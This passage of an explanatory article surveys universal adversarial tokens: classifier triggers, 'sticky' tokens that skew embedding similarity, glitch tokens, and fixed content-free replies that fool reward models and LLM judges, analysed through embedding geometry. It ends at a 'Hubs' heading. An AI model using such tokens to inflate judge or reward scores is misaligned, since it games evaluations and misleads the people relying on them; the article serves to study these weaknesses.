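# Why certain tokens become universal adversarial tokens: explanations from training data, embedding geometry and the pretraining objective

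## What is a universal adversarial token?

A universal adversarial token is a word, word fragment, punctuation mark or control symbol that shifts a language model's output in the same way on nearly every text it is added to. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers adapt the same kind of network to sort texts into classes, measure how alike two texts are, and grade other models' answers. In all these uses, the effect of an added word normally depends on the words around it. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of one sentence and turns another into nonsense. By contrast, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, reported a single English word that, when placed at the front of a sentence, caused the same wrong answer in 99.43% of one class of test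 cases.

Most words have no such power, although a model's vocabulary contains many candidates. The ten models tested in *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) have vocabularies of between about 32,000 and 262,000 entries. Researchers have traced the difference to the geometry of the vectors that represent words, how often a token occurred in training, the mechanism that mixes information between words inside the network, accidental patterns in labelled data, and the search methods used to find such tokens. Comparing these explanations requires a rough understanding of how a model processes text.

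### From a sentence to an output

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. It might cut "The film was delightful." into six tokens: *The*, *film*, *was*, *delight*, *ful* and the full stop. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of rules. Common words therefore end up whole and rarer ones in fragments. Developers also add control symbols to the vocabulary by hand, for instance to mark where a text begins. They usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller body of text (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*), so the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

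Each vocabulary entry has its own row in a large table. The row is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that the model learns and uses to represent the entry. This list is a vector called the token embedding. *Film* has the same embedding in every sentence. A vector has a length and a direction, like an arrow in ordinary space. The dot product of two vectors (multiply them number by number and add up the results) is large when both are long and point in similar directions.

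At this stage the vector for *ful* contains nothing about *delight*. The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models, mixes the vectors by a step named attention. From every token's vector the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update *ful*, it takes the dot product of the query at *ful* with the key of each token that *ful* may draw on. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) give the remaining arithmetic: the model divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector, which keeps the scores from growing too large for training, and then applies a function called softmax. Softmax turns any list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive weights that add up to one:

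$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds the products, and uses the sum to update the vector at *ful*. It does this several times in parallel in each of its many layers. Because the weights add up to one, any weight on an extra token reduces the total weight on the others.

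What happens at the end depends on the use. A model that generates text takes the final vector $h$ at the last position, computes its dot product with an output vector $u_w$ for every vocabulary entry $w$, and applies softmax again:

$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_w}}{\sum_v e^{h \cdot u_v}}$$

The result is a probability for every possible next token. Some models use one table for both the input embeddings and these output vectors, and others use two. The same probabilities can be used for classification. Slides from Stanford University (2025) show how to classify sentiment by giving the model a text that ends "The sentiment of the sentence is:" and checking which next word the model assigns the highest probability.

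An embedding model instead condenses the final vectors into a single one for the whole text, often by averaging them. This is the text embedding. Search engines and similar systems compare two text embeddings $a$ and $b$ by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The embeddings of "The film was delightful" and "I loved the movie" should have a high similarity, and each should be less similar to the embedding of a sentence about train timetables.

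Training sets all the numbers in these tables and matrices. At each position in the training text, the next-token objective assigns a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A program called an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to reduce the average loss.

Embedding models are usually trained further with a contrastive objective. The training data consists of pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. For each text, the model computes how similar its embedding is to those of its partner and a batch of unrelated texts, and softmax turns these similarities into probabilities. The loss is again the negative logarithm, this time of the true partner's probability, so training makes the embeddings of partners more similar and those of unrelated texts less similar.

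### One sequence for every input

Suppose someone wants a sentiment classifier to label "The film was delightful" as negative and is allowed to add one word. They can try words until the label flips. This is an adversarial change for a single input. It may exploit anything about that sentence, such as its short length, the tokenizer splitting *delightful* in two, or the classifier's low confidence in its original label, so the same word may have no effect on another review.

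The universal version removes this freedom. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, restate the definition that Wallace and colleagues gave in 2019:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\,L(f(x;t),\, \hat{y})\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input from a collection $D$, and $f(x;t)$ is the model's output when the sequence $t$ comes before or after $x$. The loss $L$ measures how far that output is from the target output $\hat{y}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The same $t$ has to work for every $x$, and a quirk of one sentence has little effect on the average.

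Some sequence always minimises the expression, since the vocabulary is finite and the search fixes the length of $t$ in advance, but the minimum can be surprisingly low. Because the expression is an average, the sequence that minimises it can still fail on some inputs. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and it holds only relative to a model, a target and a kind of text. Longer sequences can also be more effective. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make a classifier label positive film reviews as negative, one added word cut its accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 46%, three words cut it to 29.1% and ten cut it to 13%.

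To count as adversarial, the added text should also give no good reason for the new output, a condition the formula leaves out. Wallace and colleagues therefore barred words of praise and blame from their sentiment search. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that putting the word "bad" three times in front of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy from 91% to 38%, but a human reader might hesitate over such a review too. Their own method cut accuracy to 4%, but its phrases were made up largely of insults, so this is weaker evidence of an anomaly than the 29.1% accuracy that Wallace and colleagues reached in 2019 without sentiment words.

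### Origin in image recognition

The idea comes from research on images. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew that a tiny change to a photograph's pixels, computed for that photograph, could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one fixed pattern could do this to almost any photograph. They looked for a pattern $v$ that stays below a set size and changes the network's label for a randomly drawn image with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Their algorithm went through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, the algorithm added the smallest change that would move that image into another class, then shrank the total back to the permitted size.

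Nearly invisible patterns changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used, depending on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the borders between classes must have a similar orientation around very different images, because otherwise no single direction could cross so many of them. They also found that many different patterns worked on the same network, and that the networks assigned most of the altered images to a few classes.

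*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers had several explanations for why a change made for one image succeeds, including overfitting and the large number of pixels, but that none of these extends easily to a change that succeeds on all images. The same distinction between single-input and universal changes applies to text.

Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to text in 2019. They used the name "triggers" for universal adversarial sequences that a search finds for one chosen output. Their search was guided by gradients, meaning that it used the model's derivatives to choose the next token to try. Most of the networks they tested were older designs than the transformer, so the effect is not specific to transformers. A pixel pattern can vary by any small amount in any direction, but text can only change by whole tokens from a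 finite list. The added tokens are therefore plainly visible, and researchers can ask why a particular token works when its neighbours do not.

### Four effects that are often run together

Writers on the subject use similar language for several kinds of odd token behaviour, and the differences affect what counts as evidence.

In the 2019 work, the token changes the label a classifier assigns. The 99.43% figure comes from a task in which a model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither. The added word changed the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts". Single words drastically reduced accuracy on pairs whose correct answer was "follows" or "neither", but lowered it by only about 10 to 20 percentage points where the correct answer was already "contradicts".

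Embedding models don't output labels, so the token instead changes the similarity score between two texts. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a sticky token as one that, when inserted repeatedly into one of two texts, brings their cosine similarity to within a small margin of a fixed value, whatever the texts are about. It can raise the score of an unrelated pair and lower the score of a similar pair.

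An adversarial token for a reward model raises the score the model gives an answer. A reward model is a network that developers train on human choices between pairs of answers. It assigns a score to any answer, and developers use these scores to train other models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to a set question, such as "what is the greatest thing ever", and ranked the results. A top rank on one question does not make a token universal, since "love" is a sensible answer to that question but a poor answer to an arithmetic problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to universality, that certain fixed replies without any content won approval from many language models acting as judges,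 across mathematical and general questions. In both studies, $t$ is the whole answer rather than an addition to an otherwise complete text, and only the question varies.

The remaining effect is erratic output. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) defines glitch tokens as tokens that lead to incoherent or otherwise abnormal text when they appear in the input. Many are under-trained tokens, meaning they occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. Tang and colleagues cite reports that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their own example, a model describes an icon library when the user writes "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when the user leaves out the space, because "fortawesome" is a single, faulty token.

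How common glitch tokens are depends heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues count any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or give the length of in characters, which includes 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that a model gives a probability below 1% even when the prompt leaves almost no other correct output, and typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. By either test, glitch tokens fit the formal definition badly, because the failure recurs but the output can differ each time, so there is no fixed $\hat{y}$.

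These effects may well have different causes. A classifier's labels come from examples that people labelled by hand, a similarity score from the layout of text embeddings, and a reward from human preferences. Many glitch tokens seem to come from a lack of training. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same characters, without changing the model. On average, 85.10% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tests. Since the text had not changed, the fault in those cases lay in the vocabulary entry and its vector. The same swap might not stop a word from flipping a classifier's label, because that effect may come from the word's meaning or its history in the labelled data. A token that shows one effect also does not necessarily show the others.

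### What an explanation must account for

An explanation of universal adversarial tokens has to account for why one token works on all inputs. Attention makes each token's influence depend on the tokens around it, and a model that is good at its task has learned to use that dependence. Something must therefore keep a universal token's influence largely the same across different texts, whether a film review or a sentence about trains.

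An explanation must also account for why this token is effective rather than any of the thousands of others in the vocabulary. A cause that applies equally to every token cannot do this by itself. The explanation may need to cover a small group of tokens instead of just one, because when Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different random points, the resulting triggers did about equally well. It would then need to identify what the tokens in that group have in common.

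Finally, an explanation has to predict when the effect carries over to other models, since results so far are mixed. Wallace and colleagues used two models to choose single words. The words for one class lowered the accuracy of both models by about 90 percentage points, and did the same to a third model that was not used in the search. All three had been trained on the same labelled data. In the same study, a trigger for questions beginning with "who" succeeded 48.3% of the time on the reading-comprehension model it was made for, but 4.2% of the time on another. The image patterns of 2016 partly carried over, changing 39% to 74% of labels on networks they were not made for.

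Glitch tokens transfer between models less often than a shared vocabulary would suggest. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes, which use the same tokenizer, had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. Christian and colleagues' rankings differed sharply even between reward models from the same developer. An effect caused by shared training data should appear in other models trained on that data, whereas an effect caused by the particular weights from one training run should not.

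## Which tokens have been found to work on every text?

In the largest published search for universal tokens, Chen and colleagues examined the vocabularies of 40 embedding model checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from 14 model families, released between 2019 and 2025, and reported 868 sticky tokens. They scored nearly every usable token in each vocabulary, whereas a search for triggers stops at tokens that cause one chosen output. Their survey is therefore the best available evidence on what the effective tokens have in common.

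### "Lucrarea" and "and"

The first known sticky tokens came from a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle. Contestants had to guess what instruction a language model had followed when it rewrote a text. According to Yüksel, the organisers embedded each guess and the true instruction with a Sentence-T5 model, then scored the guess by the cube of the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Contestants noticed that a few tokens raised the score of almost any guess. One was the control symbol that marks the end of a text. Another was "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", which they reportedly found while looking for ordinary text whose embedding resembled that of the end marker.

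*Sentence-T5* models are adapted from the language model T5. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) notes that T5's developers built its vocabulary from English, French, German and Romanian text in a ratio of 10:1:1:1, which may explain why a mostly English vocabulary contains a long Romanian word as a single token.

Chen and colleagues examined the effect in Sentence-T5-base, the smallest of the four versions they tested. They drew 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, computed the similarity of every pair, and picked pairs at intervals of 0.02 in similarity, from the least similar to the most. They then repeatedly added the same token to one sentence of each pair. Adding "lucrarea" moved the similarities towards about 0.8, while adding "and" changed them much less. The movement was not always steady, and some pairs responded differently from others.

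The comparison shows that repetition alone does not produce the effect. In one design described in *Sentence-T5* (2021), the text embedding is the average of the model's final vectors for all tokens. Adding eight copies of any token to a ten-token sentence should shift this average somewhat, because the copies supply eight of the eighteen vectors. Since "and" and "lucrarea" supply the same number of vectors, the difference in their effects must come from what those vectors contain or from how the copies alter the vectors of the other tokens.

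### The definition

Chen and colleagues call a token $t$ sticky if, for all texts $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$|\,\text{sim}(s_1,\, I(s_2, t, n)) - u\,| \le \epsilon$$

Here $I(s_2, t, n)$ is the second text with $n$ copies of $t$ inserted. The condition must hold whether the copies go at the beginning, at the end or in random positions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is a small number chosen for each model. The target $u$ is the average similarity between all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary, with each token run through the whole model as if it were a complete text. $u$ ranges from 0.19 in all-mpnet-base-v2 to 0.88 in sup-simcse-roberta-base.

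Fixing the target at $u$ excludes some universal tokens. In a model where $u$ is 0.8, a token that pulled every similarity to 0.3 would be just as universal, but it would not count as sticky. The choice of $u$ came from Sentence-T5-base, where the average similarity between tokens was about 0.8 and "lucrarea" pulled sentence similarities to about the same value. Chen and colleagues show similar curves for five other combinations of model and token.

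$u$ may not be the right target for all 40 checkpoints. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that many embedding models learn from pairs of sentences, so a single word may be unlike anything in that training data. Models differ greatly in how well they handle single words, and the differences do not follow model size. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with eight billion parameters, does poorly, while all-mpnet-base-v2, with about 110 million, does well. In some models, $u$ may therefore partly measure how the model handles unusual input.

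### Four steps from a vocabulary to a list

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long. Even with only 200 pairs, Chen and colleagues needed 25 hours to process one seven-billion-parameter model. Their detector therefore narrows the search in four steps.

1. It takes sentence pairs from ten English datasets that researchers use to test similarity scores, and keeps only the pairs whose similarity is below $u$.
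2. It removes tokens that do not decode into readable text and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. Control symbols stay in.
3. It draws $k = 5$ of the remaining pairs, inserts each token $n = 8$ times into one sentence of each pair, and gives the token a score. The top 2% of tokens form a shortlist.
4. It tests each shortlisted token on all the pairs kept in the first step, in all three placements. A single result further than $\epsilon$ from $u$ disqualifies the token.

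The score in the third step is

$$\frac{M^{+} + \alpha F^{+}}{M^{-} + \beta F^{-} + \text{sim}(s_1, t) + \gamma}$$

where $M^{+}$ is the total rise in similarity over the sampled pairs and $F^{+}$ is the share of pairs that rose. $M^{-}$ and $F^{-}$ are the same quantities for falls, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small weights, and $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. The term $\text{sim}(s_1, t)$ lowers the score of a token that already resembles the sentence, since such a token could raise the similarity through its meaning.

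In Sentence-T5-base, 32,097 of the 32,100 vocabulary entries survived the second step, 642 reached the shortlist and 21 passed the final test.

Requiring a sticky token to work in all three placements is strict, because the token has to reach the target even where added text has the least influence. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* reports that adding irrelevant text at the start of a document lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than adding it at the end.

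The detector's first step discards pairs whose similarity is already above $u$, so it does not test whether a token lowers high similarities. A token that raises every low similarity to roughly $u$ but leaves highly similar pairs unchanged would pass, although the definition requires it to pull all pairs towards one value. The Wikipedia curves include pairs on both sides of $u$, but they cover only a handful of tokens. The figure of 868 is therefore best read as a count of tokens that reliably raise low similarities to near $u$.

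The score also favors rises, and it may exclude relevant tokens because it penalizes resemblance to the text. A token whose embedding is close to those of most texts could plausibly have a universal effect, but $\text{sim}(s_1, t)$ would lower its rank.

The other 98% of tokens never reach the final test, so it is unclear how many sticky tokens the shortlist misses. Chen and colleagues report 92.1% accuracy for their settings in Sentence-T5-base, but they measured it against a longer run of the same detector, which used ten insertions and ten sampled pairs. The shorter run therefore mostly agrees with the longer one. Checking the shortlist would require testing tokens left off it on all the pairs.

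The tolerance also differs from model to model. Chen and colleagues say they set it from the spread of the shortlisted tokens' distances from $u$, at the conventional cutoff for outliers. It ranges from 0.025 for nomic-embed-text-v1.5 to 0.209 for GritLM-7B. In GritLM-7B, where $u$ is 0.63, any final similarity between 0.42 and 0.84 is acceptable. In a note, they also attribute the tolerances to a standard deviation. For six checkpoints, the published tolerance matches, to four decimal places, the standard deviation of the similarities between tokens, so they may not have used the same rule throughout.

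### Control symbols, foreign characters and ordinary words

Of the 868 sticky tokens that Chen and colleagues counted, 64 (about 7%) are special or control tokens, such as the markers for the end of a text, for padding or for a hidden word. Another 191 (about 22%) contain characters outside the English alphabet. At least 613 (about 71%) belong to neither group. These counts give a different impression from their abstract, where they write that sticky tokens "often originate from special or unused entries in the vocabulary" and from fragments of words in several languages.

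The remainder includes punctuation and pieces of English words, such as "astically" and "versible", but also many complete and unremarkable words.

| Checkpoint | Vocabulary | Sticky tokens | Some of the examples given by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base | 32,100 | 21 | lucrarea, grains, photographed |
| e5-base | 30,522 | 21 | generating, absorbing, heating, carpet, human |
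| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 30,522 | 15 | actively, intended, intercepted, uploaded |
| GritLM-7B | 32,000 | 17 | adventures, promoting, nine, folks, village |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 32,000 | 46 | который, которых, годи, Jahrhund |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 151,643 | 103 | commenting, solver, Checking, Steering |

Chen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, partly for readability, so the table does not show what share of sticky tokens are whole words. It does show that neglected vocabulary entries are not the full explanation, since "carpet" and "human" are common English words and e5-base is unlikely to have had too little training on them. Verb forms such as "generating", "intended" and "commenting" recur in several models, and the survey does not explain why.

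Most sticky tokens are not control symbols, but a control symbol is far more likely to be sticky than a token picked at random. The end marker is one of 32,100 entries in the T5 vocabulary, yet it was sticky in all eleven T5-based checkpoints. The same vocabulary has about a hundred reserved placeholders, and one of them was sticky in eight of the eleven. Chen and colleagues describe the placeholders as unused in pretraining, which is doubtful because T5's pretraining replaces stretches of text with these placeholders.

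The case is weaker for characters outside the English alphabet. Chen and colleagues suggest that thin coverage of other languages in pretraining may make such tokens sticky, but they do not report what share of each vocabulary these tokens make up. That share must differ greatly between an English vocabulary and a multilingual one such as that of jina-embeddings-v3, which has 250,002 entries. Without that share, a figure of 22% could mean that these tokens are sticky more often than others or less often. The group also includes tokens that are not fragments, such as mathematical symbols and "который", a very common Russian word for "which".

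### Large differences between models

The number of sticky tokens per checkpoint ranges from 2 in SFR-Embedding-2_R to 103 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, with a median of 18. The counts for the 40 checkpoints add up to 868, but this total includes a token once for each checkpoint in which it is sticky, so the number of distinct tokens is smaller. By the published counts, sticky tokens make up between 0.003% and 0.14% of the vocabulary, well below the upper limit of 1% that Chen and colleagues state.

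Neither the size of a model nor the size of its vocabulary predicts how many sticky tokens it has. For the T5-based checkpoints, Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.127 between model size and number of sticky tokens (p = 0.706), where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Recalculating it from the published counts gives about −0.10, which is also close to 0. However, eleven checkpoints are too few to reveal a weak relationship. Comparing two versions of gte-Qwen2 with the same vocabulary is more informative. The version with 1.5 billion parameters has 5 sticky tokens, and the version with 7 billion has 103.

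Unequal tolerances might explain some of this spread, but not all of it. SFR-Embedding-2_R has 2 sticky tokens at a tolerance of 0.124, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral has 46 at a stricter tolerance of 0.057.

The training that turns a language model into an embedding model seems to affect which tokens become sticky. GritLM-7B, e5-mistral-7b-instruct and the two SFR models are all adapted from the language model Mistral 7B and share a vocabulary. Yet GritLM-7B has 17 sticky tokens, e5-mistral-7b-instruct has 31, and the two SFR models have 2 and 46. The listed examples are mainly English words in GritLM-7B and mainly Russian ones in SFR-Embedding-Mistral.

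The starting point appears to matter too. The examples include "Lucrarea" for all three base-sized models built on T5, and the French word "consacré" for the two largest. All five models use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain why the examples change with size. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chen and colleagues chose some examples for their similarity across models, and a token missing from the examples may still be sticky.

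### Effects on search and clustering

Chen and colleagues then measured whether sticky tokens make embedding models worse at their usual work. They tested 11 models on 16 tasks from a standard benchmark, adding either sticky tokens or the same number of random ones to the beginning or end of the texts. The added tokens equalled 10% of each text's length, usually a much smaller share than eight copies in a short sentence.

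In SciFact, one of the 16 tasks, a model has to find scientific papers relevant to a given claim. The best possible score is 100.

| Model | Unaltered text | Random tokens added | Sticky tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| instructor-base | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 79.55 | 79.68 | 72.61 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 73.91 | 74.51 | 72.63 |
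| e5-base | 71.88 | 71.36 | 70.95 |

Sticky tokens lowered Sentence-T5-base's score by 42%, while random tokens barely changed it. On NFCorpus, a medical search test, its score fell from 28.64 to 13.65 with sticky tokens and to 28.48 with random ones. Sticky tokens lowered e5-base's scores barely more than random ones did on either test. This difference between the models is consistent with the definition, because a search engine uses only the order of the similarity scores. If a token moves all the scores closer together without changing their order, the results stay the same.

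The statistical evidence is modest. Chen and colleagues report that sticky tokens did significantly more harm than random tokens, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.017 and an average difference of 2.23 points. That result can be reproduced from 30 of the comparisons, covering five models on six tasks. Without Sentence-T5-base, the p-value rises to about 0.18, so the result depends largely on one model. The comparisons are also not independent, because each model and each task appears in several of them.

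Random tokens did more harm than sticky ones in 62 of the 176 comparisons. This happened on 12 of the 16 tasks for UAE-Large-V1, whereas sticky tokens did more harm on every task for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. On average, sticky tokens did the most extra harm to gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct (4.4 points more than random tokens), e5-mistral-7b-instruct (4.1) and Sentence-T5-base (3.1). The first two have about seven billion parameters each, which does not fit Chen and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are more robust, for which they cite UAE-Large-V1, a model with 335 million parameters.

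### Newer models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the survey with embedding models released this year. Chen and colleagues also left out models available only as online services, such as OpenAI's and Google's, partly because their vocabularies are hard to obtain. It is therefore unknown whether the newest models have sticky tokens, or how many.

Some later work bears on the two causes that Chen and colleagues propose, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone and the large share of attention that sticky tokens receive. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang studied 38 models and found that each model's embeddings contain a nearly identical average vector whatever the sentence. They tested the effect of removing that vector, but did not insert tokens. *Reducing Representational Interference in Retrieval Embeddings with Trainable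 Prefix Tokens* (2026) notes that some tokens draw a great deal of attention while carrying little meaning, and that this disturbs text embeddings. It proposes putting trained tokens in front of each text to absorb the unwanted information. If sticky tokens work through the same mechanism, such a prefix should weaken them, which researchers could check by running the detector on a model with and without it.

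## Does a direction shared by all embeddings explain the effect?

The best-developed explanation for sticky tokens is geometric. In most embedding models, the embeddings of unrelated texts point in roughly the same direction. A token that pushed any text along this shared direction would change that text's similarity to every other text. Chen and colleagues proposed a version of this idea as a conjecture that still needed rigorous validation. Averages published since then allow a rough check.

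### A cone and its axis

If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between unrelated items would be about zero, but it is often much higher. Researchers call this anisotropy and picture the embeddings as crowded into a cone. Chen and colleagues used the average similarity between two single tokens as their target $u$. It is 0.20 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.74 in e5-base, 0.84 in instructor-base and about 0.8 in Sentence-T5-base.

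Ren and colleagues found the mean direction, which is the axis of the cone, by averaging the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences in each of 38 models. Nearly all these models return vectors of length 1, so the length of the average vector $\mu$ measures how closely the embeddings align. It would be 0 if they cancelled out and 1 if they were identical. Ren and colleagues report 0.84 for Sentence-T5-base and 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

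Any embedding $v$ of length 1 then splits into two parts:

$$v = a\,\hat{\mu} + r$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is $\mu$ rescaled to length 1, $a$ is the cosine similarity between $v$ and the axis, and $r$ is perpendicular to the axis. The remainder $r$ holds most of what distinguishes one text from another. The similarity between two texts $x$ and $y$ is

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = a_x a_y + r_x \cdot r_y$$

The second term averages to zero over many unrelated pairs, which leaves the product of the two positions along the axis. In Sentence-T5-base the average $a$ is 0.84, so unrelated sentences have an average similarity of 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71.

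Suppose a token moves a text all the way to the axis. The text's $a$ becomes 1 and its $r$ disappears, because the length is fixed. Its similarity to any other text $y$ is then $a_y$, which averages 0.84. The similarity of an unrelated pair would rise from 0.71 to about 0.84, and that of a pair of near-paraphrases would fall from 0.95 to about the same value. The account therefore explains why a sticky token can raise some similarities and lower others.

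An average $a$ of 0.84 puts a typical sentence about 33 degrees from the axis, which is farther than the word "cone" may suggest. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work on evading safeguards, which found text embeddings concentrated near the cone's boundary, so a text on the axis would be unusual.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a sticky token pulls a sentence towards a focal point, "potentially the origin", and also write that it is probably pulling pairs towards a dominant direction. The dominant direction is a better candidate. The origin cannot be the focal point where similarity is measured by cosine, because shrinking a vector towards the origin leaves its direction unchanged.

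In the survey, models with narrower cones don't tend to have more sticky tokens, as they should if a narrow cone makes tokens sticky. The two models with the widest cones, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, have 24 and 21 sticky tokens, while instructor-base, whose cone is narrower, has 12. The model with the most sticky tokens, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct with 103, has an average similarity between tokens of only 0.26. However, all 40 checkpoints were anisotropic to some degree, so the survey had no isotropic model for comparison.

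### Does the token move a text to the axis?

The geometric account makes a numerical prediction that Chen and colleagues did not calculate. It follows from simple algebra. Take $n$ embeddings of length 1 whose average pairwise similarity is $u$. The squared length of their mean is

$$\|\mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} v_i \cdot v_j = \frac{1+(n-1)u}{n} \approx u$$

when $n$ is large. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, use the same identity to study long texts. The mean therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{u}$, and so does the average similarity between the whole collection and a text on the axis:

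$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i \cdot \hat{\mu} = \|\mu\| \approx \sqrt{u}$$

A simpler possibility is that the copies of the token may outweigh the original text, so that the embedding becomes that of an unrelated text. Its average similarity to the rest would then be $u$, the same as for any unrelated pair. For $u = 0.8$, a move to the axis would give a similarity of 0.89, and replacement would give 0.80. "lucrarea" pulls similarity to about 0.8, which seems to favor replacement.

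However, their value of $u$ comes from single-token texts, while the experiment with "lucrarea" used sentences from Wikipedia. Ren and colleagues' figure of 0.84 also comes from Wikipedia sentences, so it is the better value to use here. With this value, the predictions become 0.71 for a replacement and 0.84 for a move to the axis. The reported 0.8 is between the two, somewhat closer to the second.

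The values 0.8 and 0.84 are too close to settle the question. The 0.8 is an approximate median taken from a plot. Chen and colleagues also picked sentence pairs evenly across the range of similarities, so very dissimilar pairs are overrepresented. These pairs probably include sentences unusually far from the axis, which would lower the average after a move to the axis to somewhat below 0.84.

The average similarity between a fixed text and a collection is the dot product of the text's embedding with $\mu$. This is at most $\|\mu\|$, and only a text exactly on the axis reaches that limit. The table shows how near the axis a text must be to reach the survey's target, the average similarity between tokens, for six models that both studies covered.

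| Model | Average similarity between unrelated sentences | Target for sticky tokens | Highest possible average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| e5-base | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| e5-small | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-T5-base | 0.71 | about 0.8 | 0.84 |

The third column comes from Chen and colleagues and the last from Ren and colleagues. Squaring the last column gives the second.

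In five of the six models, the target is closer to the highest possible value than to the average for unrelated sentences. In bge-base-en-v1.5, a text that averages 0.53 must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 with the axis, while a typical sentence has 0.59. Sticky tokens in these models therefore seem to move texts closer to the axis than ordinary sentences are. In e5-base, the numbers fit a replacement better.

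Three features of the survey weaken this inference. Its tolerances allow the true averages to lie below the target. The detector also used sentences from similarity tests, whose mean embedding has its own direction and may be longer than the mean for Wikipedia. A longer mean would explain how the target for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can lie above the supposed maximum. The sample is also selective, since only tokens that reach this target count as sticky.

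The two explanations may also overlap. In all six models, the embeddings of lone tokens are more similar to one another than those of sentences are. If a lone token's embedding lies close to the axis because the token has little content, then replacing a text with that token has nearly the same effect as moving the text's embedding to the axis. The cosine similarity between $\hat{\mu}$ and the embedding of "lucrarea" on its own would show whether that token lies close to the axis.

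### The same words in front of every text

Ren and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles inserting a universal token, though for a different purpose. They tested whether the mean direction of embeddings from multilingual-e5-large-instruct depends on the instruction that users put before a text. They embedded 100,000 sentences without an instruction, then with a web search instruction, then with a classification instruction.

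The search instruction barely changed the mean embedding, rotating it by 7.8 degrees and increasing its length from 0.849 to 0.861. The classification instruction rotated it by 29.7 degrees and increased its length to 0.926. The square of this length is the average similarity between two unrelated sentences, which rises from 0.72 without an instruction to 0.86 when both sentences carry the classification instruction.

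When only one of the two sentences carries the instruction, the average similarity is the dot product of the two mean vectors, 0.68, which is slightly lower than 0.72. The instruction therefore makes the altered texts much more similar to each other but not to unaltered ones. It moves them in a common direction that is clearly different from the original axis. The instruction is several words long rather than a single token, and developers trained this model to respond to instructions, but the result still shows that a fixed addition can affect texts nearly uniformly without pushing them towards the center of the cone.

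By contrast, the language of the texts made little difference. Ren and colleagues recomputed the mean from texts in ten languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and its cosine similarity with the English mean was 0.973. Pushing embeddings along the axis should therefore work for texts in most languages the model handles.

### Hubs

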